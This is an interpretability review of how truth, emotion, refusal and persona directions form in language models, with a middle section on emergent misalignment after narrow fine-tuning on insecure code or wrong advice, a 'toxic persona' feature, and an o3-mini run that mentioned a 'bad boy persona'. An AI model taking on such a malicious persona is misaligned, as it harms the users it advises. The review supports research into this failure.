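### What the model gains by judging the first pair

Suppose the model has memorised every fact and has to predict the second attribute. If it ignores the first pair, its best policy is to put about 99% of the probability on the memorised answer and spread the remaining 1% evenly over all 512 attributes. In a false text, the actual attribute then usually gets a probability of about 0.00002, which gives a loss of 10.8 (minus the natural logarithm of the probability). A model that detects that the first pair is false can spread all of the probability evenly over the attributes, which gives a loss of 6.2.

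In true texts, judging the first pair saves just 0.01. Averaged over true and false texts, and with many possible attributes, the saving is

$$-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of true texts.

| Share of true texts | Average saving |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0 |

The link between the two pairs was perfect in all of these experiments, because each text was either true throughout or random throughout. $\rho$ does not measure the strength of that link.

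### Facts first, truth later

The main model had one attention layer with a single head, followed by normalisation, and no feed-forward network. It trained on 50,000 batches of 128 texts. During training, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted probes to the activation at the second subject, where the model predicts the second attribute, to separate true from false texts. They used equal numbers of true and false texts for the probes.

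Within the first 1,000 batches the model memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of true texts. It was just as confident in the memorised attribute in false texts, where it was almost always wrong. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, the probes abruptly began to succeed. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute whenever the first pair was false. So in this model the direction became readable and useful at about the same time, whereas for subject–verb agreement in Pythia, the probe succeeded well before the behaviour appeared.

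The order makes sense, because a model can't recognise *France Lima* as false before it has learned that *France* goes with *Paris*. This doesn't explain why the delay was so long. Part of the reason may be that recognising false texts would have reduced the loss only slightly, since with 99% true texts, a batch of 128 contains just over one false text on average.

### How normalisation produces the direction

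*Normalisation* rescales an activation to a standard length. Transformers do this routinely to keep training stable, but here it also creates the truth direction.

To see how, Ravfogel and colleagues built a simpler version with 20 facts. In this version, every token has its own coordinate, attention weighs all the tokens so far equally, and training changes only one matrix. In the trained matrix, a subject adds its correct attribute, an attribute adds the subject it belongs to, and each subtracts itself. When a subject and attribute match, their contributions largely cancel.

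Three coordinates are enough for the example that follows. The first is always 1 and marks the position in the text. *France* adds −1 to the second coordinate and *Paris* adds 1. *Japan* adds −1 to the third and *Tokyo* adds 1.

| Pair | Before normalisation | Length | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris (true) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Japan Tokyo (true) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
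| France Tokyo (false) | (1, −1, 1) | 1.73 | (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |
| Japan Paris (false) | (1, 1, −1) | 1.73 | (0.58, 0.58, −0.58) |

Before normalisation, the true pairs lie exactly halfway between the two false ones. A linear probe gives the midpoint of two activations the average of their scores, so it can't put both false pairs on one side of a boundary and the true pairs on the other. The difference between the true and false means is also zero. Only the length of the activation carries information about whether a pair is true.

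Dividing each vector by its length makes the first coordinate 1 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, so a boundary at 0.8 separates them. The difference of means is then (0.42, 0, 0), which gives a direction for truth. Ravfogel and colleagues prove for their simplified model that a linear boundary can separate true pairs from false ones with normalisation but not without it.

The same rescaling also changes the model's predictions. A true text has a shorter activation, so rescaling enlarges the part that favours the second subject's answer and makes the model more confident. In a false text, the first subject's correct attribute doesn't cancel and ends up with the same score as the second subject's correct attribute, so neither can get more than half of the probability.

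The fully trained model, which learns its own embeddings and attention, seems to use a similar method. Along the main axis of its embedding table, each subject is roughly the negative of its attribute, and attention averages the two. Probes did no better than chance before normalisation but succeeded after it.

### When the direction does not form

Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of true texts from 0.5 to 1. The direction appeared later as the share rose, but it failed to form only when every text was true, and still appeared at 0.999. The saving in the table is about seven times smaller at 0.999 than at 0.99, which may explain the delay, but Ravfogel and colleagues don't yet have a theory that predicts the timing.

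When trained without false texts, the model learned to attend only to the second subject, because the first pair didn't help it predict the second attribute and only interfered. As a result, information about the first pair never reached the position where the model predicts the second attribute. The model therefore could not detect false texts when the researchers gave it some.

When the researchers removed false statements from the training text, the truth direction disappeared. A study of released checkpoints could not have found this, because Pythia and OLMo had already trained on both true and false statements. Such a study can show how many tokens a model had seen when the direction appeared, but it can't test what happens without the false statements.

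In the simplified model, attention is fixed, so the model can't learn to ignore the first pair. The truth direction formed in this model even when every training text was true. The model could then separate false texts from true ones, although it had never trained on a false text and judging truth had not improved its predictions. Cancelling the first pair probably still helped by removing competing answers, with the truth direction forming as a by-product. A direction that improves predictions may therefore have formed for some other reason. This complicates the argument that models represent emotions because doing so helps them predict what people write.

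Ravfogel and colleagues describe the link between neighbouring statements as a key prerequisite, but they don't report the obvious control, a run in which the program decides the truth of each pair separately. In that run the model would gain nothing from judging the first pair, so by their account its attention should again learn to ignore that pair. The experiments so far show that false texts are necessary in the fully trained model, but they don't test whether false statements have to cluster.

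The probe's final AUC also depended on the model's width. With 32 numbers per activation, it was about 0.5 regardless of the number of facts. With 64, it was 0.92 for 512 facts and 0.75 for 4,096. With 128, it was 0.96 for 512 facts and 0.89 for 4,096. The narrowest model may have lacked the capacity to memorise the facts it needed for the comparison.

### More layers and ordinary sentences

Models with two or three layers also memorised first and separated true from false later, but the separation could form at a different token. In four of five runs of a three-layer model, the activation at the first attribute already separated true from false after one layer, and the next layer copied the result to the second subject. In other runs, the model gathered all the information at the second subject, as the one-layer model did. Probing only the first attribute would have found a truth direction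 in some runs and missed it in others, even though the data were the same.

Ravfogel and colleagues then used real sentences, such as ones about where someone works or which language they speak. They paired each sentence with another of the same truth value, again with 99% true, and trained small transformers that had feed-forward networks and up to nine layers. The models again memorised the facts quickly and developed a truth direction later. By the end of training, the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly for the relation the paper describes in detail. In the one-layer model, probe accuracy rose, dipped and rose again, so a researcher with only a few checkpoints could have dated the direction's formation to either rise.

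Each of these models was trained on only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't show how a single direction could come to cover languages, birthplaces and arithmetic. Truth directions in large models are interesting because they cover such different kinds of fact.

### Llama and Pythia

Large pretrained models show some of the expected behaviour. When Llama 3 8B completed a sentence about someone's language, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Probes separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Adding three times the true-minus-false difference at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable again, even after false sentences.

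The evidence on timing is less convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues also gave checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B groups of four statements, in which the first three were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the fourth correctly, how well a probe could tell true contexts from false ones, and how much more spread out the model's predictions were after false contexts than after true ones (the difference in *entropy*).

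| Step | Correct completions | Probe AUC | Entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.759 | 0.329 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

They see something like the two phases, but the numbers fit one gradual process at least as well. By step 3,000 the entropy difference had reached 42% of its final value and correct completions only 28% of theirs, so the effect of false context was already growing before memorisation finished. The probe is also noisy, since its AUC of 0.383 at random weights is further from 0.5 than its result at step 3,000.

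Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases are less distinct in a real model because it keeps being trained on new facts. If so, each fact might still go through both phases, but at different times. One could test this by grouping facts by the checkpoint at which Pythia first completes them correctly and looking for a delay between the phases within each group.

Truth probes also appear to improve slowly during training in other models. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of a truth probe on OLMo 3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the main pretraining stage, and to 0.111 in the released base model. Training creates the signal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 for four kinds of probe on a Llama model with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

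In Pythia, the separation builds up over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates it. They present their small model as showing one way a truth direction can form, and it may well form differently in large models.

### What "true" means in these models

False answers in the small experiment are random, whereas people's false beliefs often follow from one another. Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. A model that only copied frequencies would assign the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59%, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, even the largest of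 these models assigned it only 49%. Krestnikov measured answers, not directions, but the result suggests that a direction learned from data with consistent errors might track which of two systems of belief a text follows.

Real statements can also sound true without being true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models obvious truths and falsehoods as examples, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. Their performance rose and fell during pretraining instead of improving steadily. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) warns that truth probes can detect whether a sentence is negated. The four-token texts contain no negation, no misconceptions and no statements between true and false, so these problems can't arise in them.

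### The same experiment for a mood

Nobody appears to have grown an emotion direction in this way, but the design would carry over. What follows is a proposal.

Each text would describe one person's reactions to two situations. The text would never name the person's mood, friendly or hostile, but the mood would make some reactions more likely. The same reaction could fit either mood, depending on the situation. For example, laughing is friendly after a joke but hostile after someone falls, while silence is cold after a joke but considerate after a fall. If laughter and silence are equally common in both moods, the model can't infer the mood from word counts and has to relate each reaction to its situation, so a direction that formed here could not be a summary of which words go together.

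The researchers would set the probability that the mood carries over from the first situation to the second. Suppose the moods are equally common and people react in keeping with their mood 90% of the time. The first reaction then lowers the average loss on the second by 0.22 if the mood always carries over and by 0.05 if it does so three times in four. If the mood carries over half the time, the first reaction doesn't lower the loss, because the second mood is independent of the first. This last setting would serve as a control that the truth experiment lacks.

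If models represent moods because they help with prediction, the mood direction should form later as moods become less persistent, and should not form at all when the moods are independent. If it forms anyway, it is a by-product. Researchers would need to run the same probe on random weights and steer with the direction. They should also include a feed-forward layer, because the cancelling trick relies on one answer being more common than the other and so doesn't apply when both moods are equally common.

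The closest existing work is *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), which had a Gemma model write 400,000 short documents while steering it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens before moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model only on these documents. A linear readout of its activations identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the steering worked.

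Jerpelea compares the hidden variable to an emotion drifting through a story, but tested only the finished model. Researchers could replace the eight directions with vectors for anger and calm, vary how long each lasts, and save checkpoints during training. However, this would not give them a condition without anger. Ordinary prose already contains such features, so even a model that Jerpelea trained on unsteered text identified the active direction more often than chance. Researchers would therefore still need the artificial texts to find out when a mood direction fails to form.

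Real stories also have more than one hidden variable. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that small models trained on several independent hidden factors represent each factor in its own set of directions, perpendicular to the others. Models with random weights lack this structure. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found overlapping sets of directions in pretrained models. An experiment could add a second variable to the mood texts, such as a formal or casual setting, and vary how strongly it correlates with mood. This would show whether correlation in the data is enough to bring the two directions closer together.

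## What post-training changes and what it builds

Ravfogel and colleagues studied small models that had no post-training, so their results don't show how turning a base model into an assistant affects a truth direction. Post-training could keep the direction, rotate it or build a new one. Emotion directions mostly seem to carry over from the base model, and *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion equally well in base and instruction-tuned models. The truthfulness direction also carries over, but the direction for refusing harmful requests largely does not.

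### Truthfulness before and after

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's finished assistant (Instruct), and a version that another developer post-trained with SFT alone. They did the same for Mistral 7B.

They found each version's truth direction by difference of means, using simple statements such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India" and false counterparts. They took the direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. They used it as a probe, and they also added it to the activations while the model labelled statements TRUE or FALSE, to try to make the model give the opposite answer.

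The steering score is the share of the possible change that the direction achieved. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages −0.8 for false statements, and steering raises it to 0.82. The change is 1.62 out of a possible 1.8, so the score is 0.9. These are the results for Instruct, with its own direction and with the base model's:

| Statements about | Probe, own | Probe, base | Steering, own | Steering, base |
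|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well as the Instruct model's own, and the two had a high cosine similarity. The SFT version and Mistral's Instruct model gave similar results. Post-training therefore kept this direction, at least for short statements that are plainly true or false.

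Du and colleagues also copied activations between models to see whether one model could use another's representation of a fact. Copying from the base model to a post-trained one almost always worked, but copying the other way often failed. The post-trained models could still use the base model's representations but had also developed new ones that the base model could not use.

### Why refusal carried over less well

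For refusal, Du and colleagues took the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then added this difference to the activations while the model answered harmless requests and counted how often the reply opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

| Llama version | No steering | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | – |
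| SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The paper concludes that the base model's refusal direction transfers poorly, and its cosine similarity with the SFT version's and Instruct's directions was very low. But the direction worked quite well in the SFT version, which it made refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for Instruct. Two developers trained the SFT version and Instruct separately from the same base model, so this difference does not show that later training made the direction stop working. The SFT version's direction made Instruct refuse 98% of harmless requests, so separate post-training runs can produce directions with much the same effect.

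The base model can already label simple statements as true or false, so the truth direction relates to a task that both models perform. But the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for Instruct. The difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests therefore mostly reflects what the requests are about, while in Instruct that difference also reflects whether the model is about to refuse.

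Transfer from Instruct to the base model was more successful, with Instruct's refusal direction also producing refusals in the base model. The base model's later layers can therefore already turn this direction into a refusal, even though harmful requests seldom activate it. Post-training might have connected harmful requests to this existing way of declining. A simpler explanation is that the direction raises the scores of words such as *sorry* and *can't* through the output table, which would produce the same opening phrases without any deeper similarity.

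### A forerunner that settles without turning

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies the same question across checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. It takes the refusal direction from the finished assistant, at the last token before its reply, and uses the same contrast between requests to find a possible precursor in the base model.

Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the forerunner settled into its final form but moved little closer to the assistant's eventual refusal direction. Its cosine similarity with its final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its cosine similarity with the refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, an angle of more than 80 degrees.

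Noise in either estimate could also produce a low cosine, so Reblitz-Richardson ran a split-half check on both directions, using 200 random splits of the prompts. Correcting the cosine then took two steps:

1. Adjust for the fact that each half has only half the prompts. The Spearman–Brown formula turns an agreement of $r$ between halves into a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$ for the full set, so 0.98 becomes 0.99.
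2. Divide the observed cosine by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{base}}\,r_{\text{assistant}}}} .$$

Both reliabilities were 0.99, so the correction raised the cosine only from 0.155 to 0.156. If both had been 0.2, the corrected value would have been about 0.78, and noise would have accounted for most of the apparent difference.

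The cosine is still higher than chance. Reblitz-Richardson compared it with the cosines for random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations, and 95% of those were below 0.070. The base model therefore has a weak precursor of the refusal direction, but it accounts for only about 2% of that direction's squared length, so "largely new" is a fair description.

The representation of moral content changed differently in the same model. Reblitz-Richardson measured it with three directions, taken from contrasts between moral and neutral texts. Their cosine similarity to the fully pretrained directions rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT then rotated the directions by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, without replacing them, and later stages left them almost unchanged.

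The fair comparison across post-training, from the base model to the assistant, is between 0.757 for moral content and 0.155 for refusal. The paper instead contrasts the 0.155 with 0.999, which is the figure for moral content between stages of pretraining. Even the fair comparison may overstate the difference between the concepts, because the refusal direction comes from a token of the chat format, on which a base model has had little training, and the reliability correction can't remove an effect of format.

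The 13 checkpoints also come from the third stage of pretraining, which extends the model to longer documents and covers less than 2% of OLMo 3's pretraining tokens. The forerunner did not turn towards refusal during this stage, but it could have done so earlier, for example during midtraining, when the developers added instruction data.

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, this result can be reconciled with Maruyama and Pace's finding that harmfulness directions from pretraining changed how often the finished OLMo 3 assistant refused. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in this model depends on a signal for harm. A direction from pretraining could therefore strengthen that signal and cause more refusals, even if the refusal direction itself is new.

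### When refusal appears

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) dates the change more closely by comparing the released post-training stages of an OLMo model. The base model rarely refused and had no direction that usefully controlled refusal. It had one by the end of SFT, and the directions found after DPO and reinforcement learning closely resembled it. Most of the direction therefore probably formed during SFT, but we can't tell how quickly without checkpoints from within that stage.

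The kind of training also affects which direction forms. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three separate ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that reason about a request before answering, and ORPO, a preference method. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. Ordinary SFT and ORPO gave the most similar directions. In Gemma, their cosine similarity was about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell to 0.72 later in the network.

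Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training objective as well as the data. Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because ORPO used about 11,000 prompts while the SFT runs used 20,000, and the reasoning examples contained text that the others lacked. They also interpret effects at the first layer as a sign that harmfulness concepts formed in pretraining, but a layer's depth is weak evidence of when a concept formed.

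Pretraining still influences what later training builds. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that were trained on different data near the end of pretraining. After SFT, they refused harmful requests at similar rates. After identical DPO training, their rates diverged, and the version with extra safety data refused most consistently. The study's F statistic, which compares differences between versions with differences between repeated runs, rose from 3.3 to 16.4. These results measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the six versions formed different refusal directions.

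### Traits nobody trained for

Developers deliberately teach refusal, but other traits appear without being taught, and these provide a different test of whether post-training reuses what is already in the model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result they called *emergent misalignment*. The training examples contained bad code but no general hostility, so the hostility may have come from something already in the model.

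In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, whose extraction method Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted, extracted directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination by prompting an assistant to show or suppress each trait. The same directions tracked changes in the trait whether a prompt or fine-tuning had caused them. Since researchers can extract these directions with prompts before the fine-tuning, the directions must already exist by then. Marks, Lindsey and Olah add in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that Chen and colleagues could break the *evil* vector into features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which are active on pretraining text about them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give more direct evidence that such directions originate in pretraining, since the directions they extracted from the base model still steered the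 finished assistant.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched for the responsible directions without choosing a trait first. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They counted a model as misaligned if its answers to 44 test prompts expressed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

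To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's pretraining text. They ran the test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. When they steered with each feature, they found ten that both caused misalignment in the original model and reduced it in the misaligned fine-tuned models.

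The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces representations of such characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these representations because they make the advice more probable. The characters do more than give bad advice, so strengthening their representations would also change the model's behaviour more broadly.

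Reinforcement learning gave a similar result in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The training used a score that favoured wrong answers and supplied no malicious text to copy. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. A single score carries little information about a whole personality, so the persona probably came from a representation the model already had.

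This evidence shows that old directions became more active, but it can't rule out new ones. Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary before the narrow fine-tuning, so a direction that first appeared during fine-tuning would have no feature of its own. Its activity would show up as reconstruction error or as a mixture of older features.

### When the change happens within a run

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, where the models still scored zero for misalignment. Each share was used to fine-tune a separate model, so the result shows that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than the behavioural test does, but not that it rises earlier within one run.

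Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, examined timing within runs. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, and saved checkpoints every few steps. Only two models became misaligned in both of their runs, and three more did so in one. For each affected run, they found the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart:

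| Model | Run | Last safe step, out of 40 | Coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 2 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B base | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment became detectable. A small change could have begun earlier without being statistically significant. The timing also differed by a factor of two between the two Qwen3-235B runs, so it is only a rough guide even for a single model.

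Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch that found a similar order, in which the model's style and persona changed first and its alignment last. Alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. Both studies measured when behaviour changed. The direction probably changes earlier if it responds to weaker training than behaviour does, as in Wang and colleagues' mixtures.

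Other researchers doubt that the change has a clear internal onset. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that activations drifted back and forth during fine-tuning, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. It also reports that no internal measure consistently predicted when misalignment would start, and that the misalignment depended on superficial properties of the training text. An existing direction could still be responsible for the misalignment, but monitoring that direction might not reliably show when it starts.

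### Do the new traits come from the base model?

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for signs of emergent misalignment in Qwen models before narrow fine-tuning. They ran 320 questions about harm and 1,414 general questions through the base and instruction-tuned versions and recorded the activations. From these they could predict 20 to 50% of the variation in how badly the fine-tuned model would answer each question.

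The result suggests that part of the pattern predates the fine-tuning, but it doesn't identify a trait direction, because activations also reflect a question's topic, and a malicious model will give more harmful answers about weapons than about gardening. Zhang and colleagues note that activations from before fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because different fine-tuning data led to harmful answers on different questions.

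*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival account in which narrow fine-tuning weakens shared directions for safe behaviour that instruction tuning had put in place. On this account, misalignment doesn't require fine-tuning to strengthen a malicious character. Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that better-aligned models deteriorated more fits this account, though those models also had more alignment to lose.

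Wang and colleagues experimented with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on bad advice caused about as much misalignment as in the ordinary version. Fine-tuning can therefore cause misalignment without undoing refusal training, though it could still have weakened other parts of the helpful assistant's behaviour.

Restoring good behaviour was also quick. After training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues brought its misalignment close to zero by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Both accounts can explain this if the assistant's original directions were still in the model.

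### Selecting a character or building a mechanism

Marks and colleagues summarize much of this evidence in what they call the *persona selection model*. According to this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

The view predicts that the effects of narrow fine-tuning depend on what the training examples suggest about their author, which erosion alone does not predict. Insecure code written for users who didn't ask for it suggests a malicious or careless author, while the same code written for users who explicitly requested it suggests a cooperative one. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the prompts to request insecure code prevented broad misalignment, although the code stayed the same.

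*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, the assistant took on traits of those characters. The stories contained no examples of how an assistant should behave, so the transfer suggests that the models represent human characters and the assistant in overlapping ways.

To compare the Assistant with other characters a model can play, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three instruction-tuned models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each. The roles differed most along a direction running from figures such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as consultants and reviewers, and the default assistant was near the professional end. When they ran the same answers through Gemma 2 27B's base model, the main components were nearly identical to those of the instruction-tuned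 version. Some of that agreement must come from using the same text for both models.

In a more informative steering test, Lu and colleagues took the direction that points from other roles towards the Assistant and added it to two base models, which then completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant draws mainly on such human characters and acquires other associations, including being an AI, during post-training.

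Selection explains why directions for traits work before and after post-training, and why a narrow change in training data can affect so much behaviour. It doesn't by itself explain why the refusal direction in OLMo 3 is nearly perpendicular to its forerunner, or why different training methods produce different refusal directions from the same base model. To explain these results, we need an account in which post-training also builds new mechanisms.

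Marks and colleagues acknowledge that not all representations come from pretraining, and they discuss the possibility that post-training adds something like a content filter around the simulated character. A new refusal mechanism would fit that description. But if every new direction counts as a filter, almost any result is consistent with the selection view, so its proponents need to predict which directions post-training will reuse.

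The refusal studies also have not tested a better candidate for reuse. They derive their forerunner by comparing harmful and harmless requests. If the Assistant's refusals come from human characters, the forerunner should be the difference between people who decline a request and people who agree to it. Researchers could extract that direction from stories in a base model and compare it with the refusal direction after SFT. A high cosine would be evidence for selection, even though the cosine for harmful requests was only 0.155.

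Existing methods may also make reuse look more common than it is. Marks and colleagues note that inherited representations may be easier for people to interpret, so researchers would find them more often. Dictionaries trained before post-training also favor inherited representations. Minder and colleagues reduced this bias by training a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models together. When they replaced the L1 penalty with a direct limit on how many features could be active, most of the features identified as chat-only were specific to the chat model. Post-training therefore builds more than refusal, and studies that look only for directions from the base model will miss those additions.

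## What timing can add to claims about meaning

Post-training keeps some directions, rotates others and adds new ones. Even a complete record of these changes wouldn't tell us what a direction means. Researchers who say that a model has a direction for anger could be making any of four claims:

- The direction marks emotion words, such as *furious* and *livid*.
- It stands for the emotion a text describes, whether or not the text names it.
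- It helps govern the behaviour of the character the model is playing, such as an assistant.
- It is a state of the model itself, whichever character the model is playing.

Checkpoints can provide evidence for or against each claim:

| Claim about the direction | Timing in its favour | Timing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marks emotion words | It forms along with word statistics and never responds to situations described without emotion words. | It responds to such situations as soon as it responds to the words. |
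| Stands for the described emotion | It starts to respond to such situations as the model gets better at predicting what people in them do. | Those predictions improve long before it responds to the situations. |
| Governs the character's behaviour | The character's choices start to depend on it when it becomes active in the character's situation. | The choices settle before it forms, or change later while its activity and effects stay the same. |
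| Is a state of the model | It comes to follow something about the model's own processing, such as repeated failure at a task, across all characters. | At every checkpoint it follows whichever character the text is about. |

More than one claim about meaning can be true of the same direction. The vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from Claude raise the scores of matching words, such as *grief*, *tears* and *lonely* for the *sad* vector. The vectors also responded to twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user who forgot their mother's birthday (*guilty*). These messages would suit a checkpoint study because early checkpoints write badly, and the model would only have to read.

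In the same test, the *loving* vector was active on all twelve messages, including one from a user whose home someone was breaking into. That user was presumably not feeling loving, so the activation fits the assistant's coming reply better than the message. Sofroniew and colleagues connect it to the assistant's tendency to respond with empathy. Checking whether the base model shows the same activation could help test the claim about behaviour. If the activation appeared only after post-training, that would suggest post-training had connected an existing direction to the assistant's behaviour. If the base model showed it too, ordinary writing about people comforting each other might be enough to explain it.

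The claim about the model itself has the least support. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors represent whatever emotion is relevant at the current token and do not persistently track the emotions of any one person or character, including the assistant.

### Early onset, late onset and depth

We cannot safely conclude from timing that a direction that forms early is shallow or that one that forms late is a sign of understanding.

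A direction that forms "early" may still form after a great deal of training. The first 1% of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage is up to 59 billion tokens, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. A direction can also form early because its concept strongly affects which words come next, as rage probably does. And it can respond to only a few words at first but to much more by the end of training, so when it forms doesn't limit what it later represents.

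A direction may form late only because what it marks is rare, so a late direction can still be shallow. For example, a direction that responds only to the word *schadenfreude* might take a trillion tokens to form and still not represent pleasure at other people's misfortunes. The test can also make a direction appear to form late, as may have happened with anger in CrystalCoder.

The order in which a direction passes two tests is more informative than a single date, but it can also mislead. Suppose that a direction grows steadily during training, and that angry and calm texts are always twice as far apart along it when they contain emotion words as when they don't. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a probe reaches 80% accuracy when the means for angry and calm texts are 1.68 apart. It will reach that accuracy first on the texts with emotion words, and on the others only after the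 direction has doubled in strength. It would look as if a direction that tracked emotion words had come to represent anger, although its relative response to the two kinds of text never changed.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by dividing one separation by the other at each checkpoint. In this example the ratio stays at 2. If the direction had started as a word marker and broadened, the ratio would start high and fall.

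### The argument from priority

The case that assistants inherit their emotion directions from pretraining usually rests on an argument like this one:

1. The base model has a direction for calm.
2. The base model had no assistant training.
3. Later training cannot have produced something that already existed.
4. The direction for calm in the finished assistant is the same direction.
5. Therefore assistant training did not produce the assistant's direction for calm.

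Premise 1 is an experimental result, and base models from several families pass the tests for it. The other premises need more care.

Premise 2 is doubtful for recent models, because Olmo 3's developers put instruction data into midtraining and Claude's base model could already describe itself as an assistant. Using an early checkpoint helps only if the assistant text came later in training. It may not have, because web text collected since late 2022 contains conversations with chatbots. If these conversations made up a thousandth of a model's pretraining data and were spread evenly through it, the first 13 billion tokens would include 13 million tokens of them, or about 26,000 conversations of 500 tokens each.

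GPT-2 is a cleaner case because it predates assistant text. For a recent model, the best test would be to pretrain it twice, once with the assistant text filtered out. The direction for calm would very likely still form without that text, because so much fiction and correspondence would remain, but its connection to the assistant character could easily be weaker.

Whether Premise 3 is true depends on what counts as existing. Stecher and colleagues found that about a third of their persistent features were already weakly active at step 0, before the model had trained on anything. By the same reasoning, training did not produce those features. Yet the damage from removing the whole group grew during training in the smaller model, so training evidently gave them most of their importance. The argument needs a stricter test of existence that a network with random weights would fail.

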